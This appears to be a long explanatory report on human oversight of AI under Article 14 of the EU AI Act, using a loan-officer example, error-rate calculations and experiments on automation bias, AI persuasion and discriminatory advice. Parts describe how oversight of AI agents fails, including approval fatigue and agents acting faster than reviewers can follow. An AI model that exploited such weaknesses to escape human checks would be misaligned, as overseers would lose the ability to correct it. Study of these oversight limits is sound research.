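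An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour lacks fitting intentions, but may fully meet the other three conditions. Ordinary job duties can also conflict with this aim. A personnel manager told to invite only the best candidates may resist correcting an unfair shortlist if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

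Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so an officer without time to read the files is not morally responsible for a wrongful refusal she missed, even if it carries her name. This reasoning can be used to recognise a "moral crumple zone", although they caution against equating their concept with legal responsibility.

Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14, as summarised by Leiden University, organises the Act's requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, her comprehension of the system, and her working environment. Authority is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and comprehension is close to what they call epistemic access. They treat the environment as a cause that helps or hinders an overseer in meeting their conditions. Making it a marker has a practical advantage, because an inspector can more easily observe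 how many files an officer receives than whether she controls her attention.

None of the three markers is about what the overseer wants. Sterz and colleagues likewise find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct rather than motives. They suggest that the Act's large penalties encourage compliance, but the duties bind organisations, so a fine changes the loan officer's motives only if the bank responds by changing her targets. They also point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. If someone typed the applicant's income incorrectly, the system may have calculated the score as designed, and an officer who studies only the score will miss the error.

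In the loan example, control over the four conditions divides roughly as follows.

| Condition | Software company | Bank | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Builds an override function that works | Authorises her to use it and acts on her decision | Decides whether to use it |
| Epistemic access | Displays the input data and explains the score | Provides the full file, training and time | Reads the file and asks questions |
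| Self-control | Designs screens that help her stay attentive | Sets her workload, breaks and variety of tasks | Can report that she is too tired to continue |
| Fitting intentions | Has almost no influence | Sets targets and decides how to treat mistakes | Brings her own conscience |

The bank strongly influences every condition and the applicant controls none of them, although she may be the only person who knows the fact that would expose the error.

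Some measures help meet one condition but undermine another. If the bank requires a written justification for every override, the officer may examine files more carefully, or she may stop overriding to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough, so a bank and a regulator could both accept the four conditions and still disagree about whether five minutes per file is sufficient.

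### Counting both kinds of mistake

An overseer can also do harm by overriding correct outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish signals from noise. Each file the loan officer reviews has one of four outcomes. If the output is wrong, overriding it is a hit and accepting it is a miss. If the output is right, overriding it is a false alarm and accepting it is a correct acceptance.

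Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 wrongly harm someone. The officer catches 60% of these and wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs. She corrects 120 errors but misses 80 and introduces 490 new ones, so the bank ends up with 570 wrong results instead of 200.

Because the overseer overrides about four right outputs for each wrong one she corrects, she reduces total harm only if letting a wrong output through is more than about four times as bad as overriding a right one. More generally, oversight reduces harm when *w* × *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* is the share of wrong outputs she catches, *F* is the share of right outputs she overrides, and *w* is how many times as bad it is to let a wrong output through as to override a right one.

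For asylum, a weight far above four is easy to defend, because sending someone back to persecution is much worse than protecting someone who didn't qualify. The right weight for lending is less clear. Some false alarms would be loans to people who cannot repay them, which cost the bank money and may leave the borrower in debt. Others would be refusals of applicants whom the system rightly recommended, and these are as bad as the harm the officer is supposed to prevent. If the bank sends her only the applications that the system recommends refusing, she cannot make these wrongful refusals, so the bank can improve the balance for applicants without making her any better at her job.

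Signal detection theory separates the overseer's ability from her willingness to object. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well she distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formula, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the loan officer this gives 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Response bias is her tendency to object when she sees a given amount of evidence. If her sensitivity stays at 1.9 and only her suspicion changes, the model predicts these results for the same 10,000 outputs:

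| Right outputs she overrides | Harmful errors corrected (of 200) | Right outputs spoiled | How much worse a miss must be for oversight to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 171 | 1,960 | 11.5 times |
| 5% | 120 | 490 | 4.1 times |
| 1% | 67 | 98 | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 23 | 10 | Can be less bad (0.4 times) |

Only the least suspicious officer reduces the total number of wrong results, and she lets 177 of the 200 harmful errors through. A warning about automation bias, which is the least that Article 14 might require, could simply make an officer more suspicious. She needs greater sensitivity, for example from better information or more time, to correct more errors without spoiling more good outputs. Training can also make her more suspicious without making her more sensitive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion,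 since an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when review is worth its cost. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *r* the probability of an error after review, *c* the cost of the review and *L* the loss from an error. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L* without review and *c* + *r* × *L* with it, so review is better only if *q* is less than 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. In the loan example, *r* is 5.7%, so even if review were free, reviewing every file would reduce the expected loss only if the system were right less than 94.3% of the time. The system is right 98% of the time. The rule assigns the same loss to every error, which is the assumption least favourable to oversight in an asylum case.

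The result is much better if the officer sees only doubtful files. If the bank could pick out 1,000 files that contained all 200 harmful errors, then at the same rates she would still correct 120 but spoil only 40. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the design features that help overseers. However, it helps only to the extent that the selection catches the harmful errors. If a system underrated women with high confidence, its output would not show that their files were doubtful.

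### What happens as systems improve

If only 20 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the same officer corrects 12 and wrongly changes 499 correct ones. Her review is now justified only if a miss is at least about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. Yet even without review, the improved system makes only 20 harmful errors, while the first system left 80 uncorrected after review. This supports Green's view that an agency should fix a faulty algorithm before it relies on staff to override it.

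A sensible officer would object less often once she knew that errors were rare. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains how the best threshold for objecting depends on how common errors are and how beneficial or harmful each outcome is. But adjusting the threshold doesn't restore much protection. If the officer's sensitivity stays the same and she overrides only 0.1% of correct outputs, she corrects about two of the 20 errors and makes ten correct outputs wrong.

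An overseer may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors have serious consequences, says that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so more accurate output can take more effort to check. It adds that better accuracy may not reduce total harm if the number of cases also grows. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

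An overseer also needs the motivation to check the AI's answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who can simply submit the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and a worker who makes an effort catches the error with probability *q*, the effort raises the chance of a correct final answer by only *p* × *q*. With a 60% catch rate, this is 1.2 percentage points when 2% of outputs are wrong, and 0.12 points when 0.2% are. An employer who pays for accuracy alone would need to offer a bonus ten times as large in the second case to make the same effort worthwhile, and the bonus grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The model doesn't cover workers who care about applicants for their own sake, but it suggests that an employer cannot sustain fitting intentions by rewarding accurate results alone.

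### Discrimination that no single file reveals

Discrimination often cannot be identified by judging each output as right or wrong, as the examples so far have done. Suppose a system selects 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women for a loan. An officer who reviews ten files of each can expect to see six men and four women selected. This gap of two is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.2 (the square root of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6). A fair system that selected half of each group would favour men by two or more in about a quarter of such samples. The biased system would show no gap, or one that favoured women, about equally often.

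Reading each file more carefully wouldn't solve this. The system also rejects 40% of the equally qualified men, so for any woman it refuses, the officer can find a comparable man who was also refused. With 1,000 files of each, the pattern is clear, because the expected gap is 200 refusals and the standard deviation is about 22. The system refuses 600 of the women and would have refused 400 if it had treated them like the men. About 200 women therefore lost a loan because of unequal treatment, but the officer can't tell from these totals which ones. The bank would have to reassess all 600 to give each of them a fair chance.

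Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. They add a third layer for enforcing legal and contractual obligations. They assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to oversight of aggregate data. The loan officer can report a suspicion, but someone else at the bank has to compile the figures and be able to suspend the system.

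The overseer also needs a standard for what counts as unfair. Langer and colleagues stress that nobody can measure how well an overseer detects unfairness without first choosing one. In the example, women's selection rate is 67% of men's, so the system fails the 80% standard that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss. It might pass a test that checks only whether the system applied the same criteria to everyone, even if one criterion was an unbroken career. An overseer who meets all four of Sterz's conditions could therefore still disagree with a court about whether a violation occurred.

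### Agents that act faster than people can review

A scoring system gives the loan officer one output per applicant. An AI agent might request documents, compare accounts, message the applicant and reject the application, with each step depending on the last. More steps give an overseer more chances to stop the agent wrongly. If each application took 20 steps and she wrongly stopped 5% of correct steps, she would interrupt 64% of the applications in which the agent made no mistakes, assuming that her own errors were independent.

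Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. They conclude that using these systems weakens the skills needed to oversee them. Part of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it supports a risk that overseers will lose skills more than it shows a measured decline.

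Small studies suggest that better displays help only partly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to work with the agent to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The last study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), also found that participants were confident while missing defects, because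 they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

Some organisations avoid the problem by letting agents run only briefly before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, seem to adjust differently. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, quotes figures showing that new users let the agent proceed without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. That may be right for programmers, who know what they want and suffer if the code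 fails. A bank employee overseeing decisions about strangers has less reason to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether the interruptions caught the important errors.

An overseer also has to interrupt the agent before the harm happens. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an agent takes irreversible actions. If the bank's agent sends an applicant's medical details to the wrong person, the loan officer can stop it from sending more but can't undo the disclosure.

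*Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes oversight in real time, oversight after a delay, and "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person limits in advance what the system may do and revises the limits with experience. It suggests that this last form may still work when agents act too fast for the other two. The bank could, for instance, bar its agent from sending out medical data or issuing a final refusal. Such limits can prevent a whole class of violations without depending on anyone's attention at the moment of decision. But the person who sets them hasn't seen the individual applicant's file, so she cannot notice an unusual circumstance that makes a permitted decision wrong.

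## Experiments on whether people catch wrong outputs

The calculations above were based on the assumption that the loan officer catches 60% of the harmful errors. To measure how many errors people actually catch, researchers plant mistakes in a system's advice and count how often participants accept them. If they randomly assign who receives the faulty advice, they can attribute any difference in decisions between the groups to the advice.

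Early work includes *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter's 2023 policy brief on the draft AI Act, cites it as evidence of automation bias. Experiments that old are a poor guide to how often people now accept a wrong risk score or a wrong chatbot answer.

### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. All ten suggestions in the first set were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. In the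 second set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. The table groups the results of both experiments by the readers' level of experience.

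| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same brain scans, with AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammography figures do not include readings made without AI, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The aneurysm experiment does include such readings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI but only seven of 30 after a false alarm, while the very experienced readers' ratings did not change.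 However, thirty readings per group from nine people is very little data.

Researchers cannot assign experience at random, so senior readers may also differ from junior ones in other ways. A third experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases. It also reports a strong protective effect of higher training level (an odds ratio of 0.09). If the same is true of loan files, a bank gets the least protection when its newest staff do the reviewing.

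### Whether a person and an AI do better together

An overseer who corrects wrong outputs may also change right ones to wrong ones, so overall performance matters too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies, comparing people working with AI against whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination performed worse by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

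This average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Organisations have the most reason to buy systems that outperform their staff, so the losses occurred where oversight duties are likely to matter most.

An update from October 2026 found the same pattern for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them outside the first meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they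 describe as a sanity check. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a weak predictor of results at any particular bank or agency.

Both sides of the oversight debate can use these numbers. The comparison with people alone favours the combination, which is relevant if a bank's loan officers would otherwise decide without AI. If the bank would otherwise let the system decide, the comparison with the AI alone matters more, and adding a person may well lower average accuracy. But the averages don't give extra weight to errors that violate someone's rights. Many of the experiments also concern people using AI as a tool, for example to write something, rather than people whose job is to monitor it.

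Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This fits Fink's view that overseers should do what people do well instead of double-checking outputs. The finding is a correlation across experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

### Doctors advised by language models

Most recent experiments with professionals involve doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half received the original recommendations,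 and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the effect on those cases was probably larger than this average. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

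*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates reliance on the AI from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see it, and in 38.8% if not.

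Doctors and AI therefore often made the same mistake independently. The remaining difference of 17 points looks like overreliance, but it was not statistically significant. Similarly, a loan applicant who proves that an officer agreed with a wrong score has not proved that the officer relied on it. Independent judgement also doesn't protect the applicant if the officer tends to misjudge the same people as the system.

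Overall, the assistant improved diagnosis. Doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The doctors without it had no reference works or other aids, so the benefit in an ordinary practice might be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. They judged whether each excerpt supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

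The 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong are the most informative about oversight. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the excerpts supported the model, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations at random, so harder questions might explain part of the gap. Still, the results show that professionals can reject a wrong answer when they have something to check it against and the check exposes its weakness. An excerpt on the right disease that doesn't prove the answer can instead lead them to accept it.

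Doctors also reject good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, than with conventional resources alone. But they left out many appropriate recommendations the model had given them, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's.

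When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems without physicians, more than 80% of the severe errors were important omissions. Such errors are hard to catch because nothing on the screen is wrong. To notice them, the overseer has to know what a complete answer would contain.

### Explanations, warnings and training

An explanation could help a loan officer see why a score is wrong, but it could also convince her that a wrong score is right. In an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), which Walter summarises, more participants recognised that an algorithm was biased when they received a simple explanation of it, but their decisions did not improve on average. Walter concludes that identifying a bad recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. For example, a loan officer might learn that the system undervalues part-time income without knowing how much to adjust a particular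 applicant's score.

Results from medicine are also discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI systems as a source of second opinions, summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps, which highlight parts of an image, made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In another study they cite, non-experts trusted an answer more when it had citations, even when the researchers had picked them at random.

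Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. This is compatible with explanations making people worse at catching wrong outputs. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, but it will also make them accept more of the wrong outputs. An organisation that tested explanations only by average accuracy could therefore mistake increased agreement for better oversight.

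Providers could try to satisfy Article 14 with a warning. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar. Its 93 participants used a dashboard with AI assessments to choose applicants for two jobs. For each job, five of the ten applicants were better suited than the rest. One group read that the system could make errors, a second read that they were responsible for the decision, and a third received only general information.

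The warning made people check more. In the first task, warned participants visited an average of 15.2 pages at one of the detailed levels of the dashboard, compared with 8.3 in the group with general information. They also rated their own decisions more highly. But they did not choose better, picking an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the group with general information picked 4.10 and 4.46. None of these differences was statistically significant. Because even the participants without a warning chose well, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

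Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend warnings, partly because participants who checked more tended to choose better. But careful people may do both, so this correlation does not show that making someone check more improves their choices. The warning demonstrably increased only checking and confidence, and applicants gain little from an overseer who is more confident but no more accurate.

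The reminder of responsibility had even less effect. Participants who read it felt more responsible, but they didn't check more or choose better. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch had suggested making users feel accountable to reduce automation bias. The hiring experiment tested only a written reminder, with no manager who would later review the decision, so real accountability could have a stronger effect.

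The evidence on training has a similar gap. In the Pakistani trial, physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. The trial could not measure whether the training helped, because all the participants had received it. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign some people to training and others to none. A bank that uses a short course to meet the training requirement in Article 26 therefore has little experimental evidence that its staff will catch errors afterwards.

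### Deciding before seeing the advice

The bank could also hide the score until the loan officer has formed her own opinion, if the software allows it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they first saw an explanation from a language model.

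People who defer less to AI may also reject more good advice, so less deference doesn't necessarily mean better detection. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither guaranteed that doctors with AI would do better than the AI alone.

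Writing down an answer first does not ensure that people keep it, either. The dermatology physicians did so and still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the model was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments that a chatbot that argues for its answer can be even harder to resist. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of their answers with an advisor, usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

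In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The model had been right in all four earlier conversations for one group, in half of them for another, and in none for a third. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Students had felt unsure about the fifth question, so Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% rate was still significantly above chance.

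The students had noticed the errors. At the end, those with the always-wrong model rated it on seven-point scales, giving it an average of 5.6 for how often it was incorrect and only 2.5 for reliability. This is a problem for a rule under which overseers should "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on a system, because people can know that an advisor is unreliable and still accept its next argument. A good record created a different danger, because when a model that had always been right gave arguments for a wrong answer, 96% of the 24 students in that situation were persuaded.

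### Feedback and warnings about specific cases

Telling participants the correct answers helped. Jones and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people given feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful models, which were always wrong, 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, so they did not learn to distrust the unhelpful ones. In the experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, feedback on past decisions helped people both recognise a biased algorithm and make better decisions, whereas the explanation improved only recognition.

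A loan officer would get much worse feedback than these participants, because the bank may never find out that a refusal was wrong. The bank could provide some of the missing feedback by having experts reassess a sample of refusals and tell her the results.

Another successful remedy directs people's attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For both groups, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating produced by three other language models and shown with a traffic light. The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those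 without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike the general warning in the hiring experiment, the traffic light showed people which recommendations to doubt. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure, because the same physicians received both. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. Models from different companies may well detect a planted mistake in a diagnosis, but if they had all learned to underrate women with career breaks, the light would be green on the files that the loan officer needs to question.

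Both remedies gave people evidence that did not come from the output they were judging. The very experienced aneurysm readers drew it from their own knowledge, and the dermatology physicians got it from excerpts that did not support the model's output. Explanations generated by the same system provide less independent evidence, and reminding people of their responsibility provides none.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

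Because these experiments assign participants at random, they can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, which workplace records seldom can. But laboratory participants work under unusual conditions. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day has 96 seconds for each. Nobody's health depended on the physicians' answers, and no employer would have blamed them for disagreeing with the AI.

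Real consequences could make people more careful, while targets, fatigue and fear of being blamed for an override could make them less careful. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. Doctors may also do better in these experiments than other overseers would, because they have years of training in the judgement the AI is making. A benefits clerk who oversees a fraud score may have no comparable expertise in fraud.

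Participants in the experiments also saw far more errors than a system in normal use should make. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and for half of the cases with flawed advice in each Pakistani trial, while the loan calculations assumed an error rate of 2%. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so the laboratory results may overstate how many errors an overseer would catch at work.

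One randomised trial in real clinics gives a more favourable impression. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes apart, which suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. This comparison did not measure whether they would have rejected a wrong assessment, because measuring that directly would have meant planting errors in the care of real patients.

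## Experiments on whether people stop discriminatory outputs

In the accuracy experiments, researchers knew the right diagnosis and could count how often doctors accepted a wrong one. Discrimination is harder to test this way, because a discriminatory output can also be an accurate prediction. If the women in a bank's records repaid less often than the men, a system that marks women down might predict repayment better than one that ignores gender. A loan officer who looked only for wrong predictions would have no reason to override it. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that her task under Article 14 goes beyond errors of accuracy to the protection of fundamental rights.

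A loan officer could fail a female applicant by accepting a refusal that an AI system recommended because of the applicant's gender, or by overriding a fair recommendation to approve the loan because the officer would rather lend to men. To tell these failures apart, an experiment has to give some people discriminatory advice and others fair advice, and measure what people decide without advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, did this with 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking.

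### How the Joint Research Centre set up its test

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper, briefly describes the experiment. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) adds detailed tables and interviews.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and played a trust game, which stood in for a loan. In the game, they decided how many points they would give back if they received 100 points that grew to 300. On average they solved 61 sums and returned 108 points. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant would perform if chosen.

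They then used these results to train four prediction models, a "generic" and a "fair" one for each scenario. All four were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The generic models, which were discriminatory, used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The fair models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy on these data from 91.7% to 84.5% in lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% in hiring.

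In the last step, the HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. They saw the same six characteristics that the generic models used. The AI graded each characteristic, and the applicant overall, on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus. Both generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

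The researchers told people with the generic AI that gender and nationality affected its grades, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the others that the fair AI minimised this effect. Both groups knew that they could ignore the advice. Questions about the experiment screened out 985 of the 2,852 professionals who started (about a third), so those who remained probably understood their instructions better than the average employee would.

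Deciders also earned €4.30 for every 100 points their choices brought in. For each person they hired, HR deciders received four points per sum that person had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. Banking deciders received whatever their chosen borrowers had returned. The average bonus was €6.00 in HR and €4.40 in banking. Like many real sales or lending targets, the payment rewarded picking good performers but not fairness.

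### What the professionals chose

Without AI, the professionals favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time, or 4.2 percentage points above even odds. A one-step higher interview score raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by 3.2 points. The professionals were also 3.5 points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. But these characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices, and they did no better than if they had picked at random.

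AI advice had little influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, deciders chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow it more. This is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because people who hardly respond to either system have little room to respond differently to the two.

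Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the AI had been fair. Those who had used the generic AI rated it about as highly as others rated the fair one, even though they had read that it could lead them to discriminate. Article 14 of the AI Act relies heavily on overseers understanding a system's limitations, but in this experiment an explicit explanation of the most important limitation did not measurably change what people thought of the system.

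The table compares the applicants that deciders chose with those that the AI recommended.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points returned by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points returned by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

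Deciders would have earned more by always following the AI, and most by always following the discriminatory one. The figures may make the models look better than they are, because the applicants in the pairs came from the same 528 people whose data had been used to train the models. Still, they illustrate a conflict that an overseer could face at work, when she is supposed to reject the advice that best serves her employer's targets.

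The fair AI removed the deciders' preference for women, which benefited men, but it did not remove bias by nationality. German deciders still favoured Germans over Italians, even though the AI gave no grades for nationality. With the generic AI, Italian applicants did worse than when people decided alone, even among Italian deciders, who had shown no such bias on their own.

The two publications differ on how the generic AI affected women. According to the conference paper, the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report describe both systems as reducing gender bias, because the generic AI's bias towards men offset the deciders' preference for women. Among male deciders, however, that report finds a reversal to a bias against women. The researchers plot these effects without listing the estimates, so their size is hard to judge. On either account,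 the generic AI shifted decisions towards men, and reviewers who knew about its bias did not fully counter the shift. Even if the two biases cancelled out on average, an individual woman could still lose a job because of the AI's grade.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit of the Joint Research Centre behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is right when oversight is compared with people deciding without AI. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, but a generic AI would then have chosen the applicant with the better grade in every pair. Deciders followed its advice only slightly more often than chance, so they probably reduced its discrimination a great deal. They did so by disregarding advice in general, which also reduced the influence of the fair AI.

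### Whether people override fair advice to suit themselves

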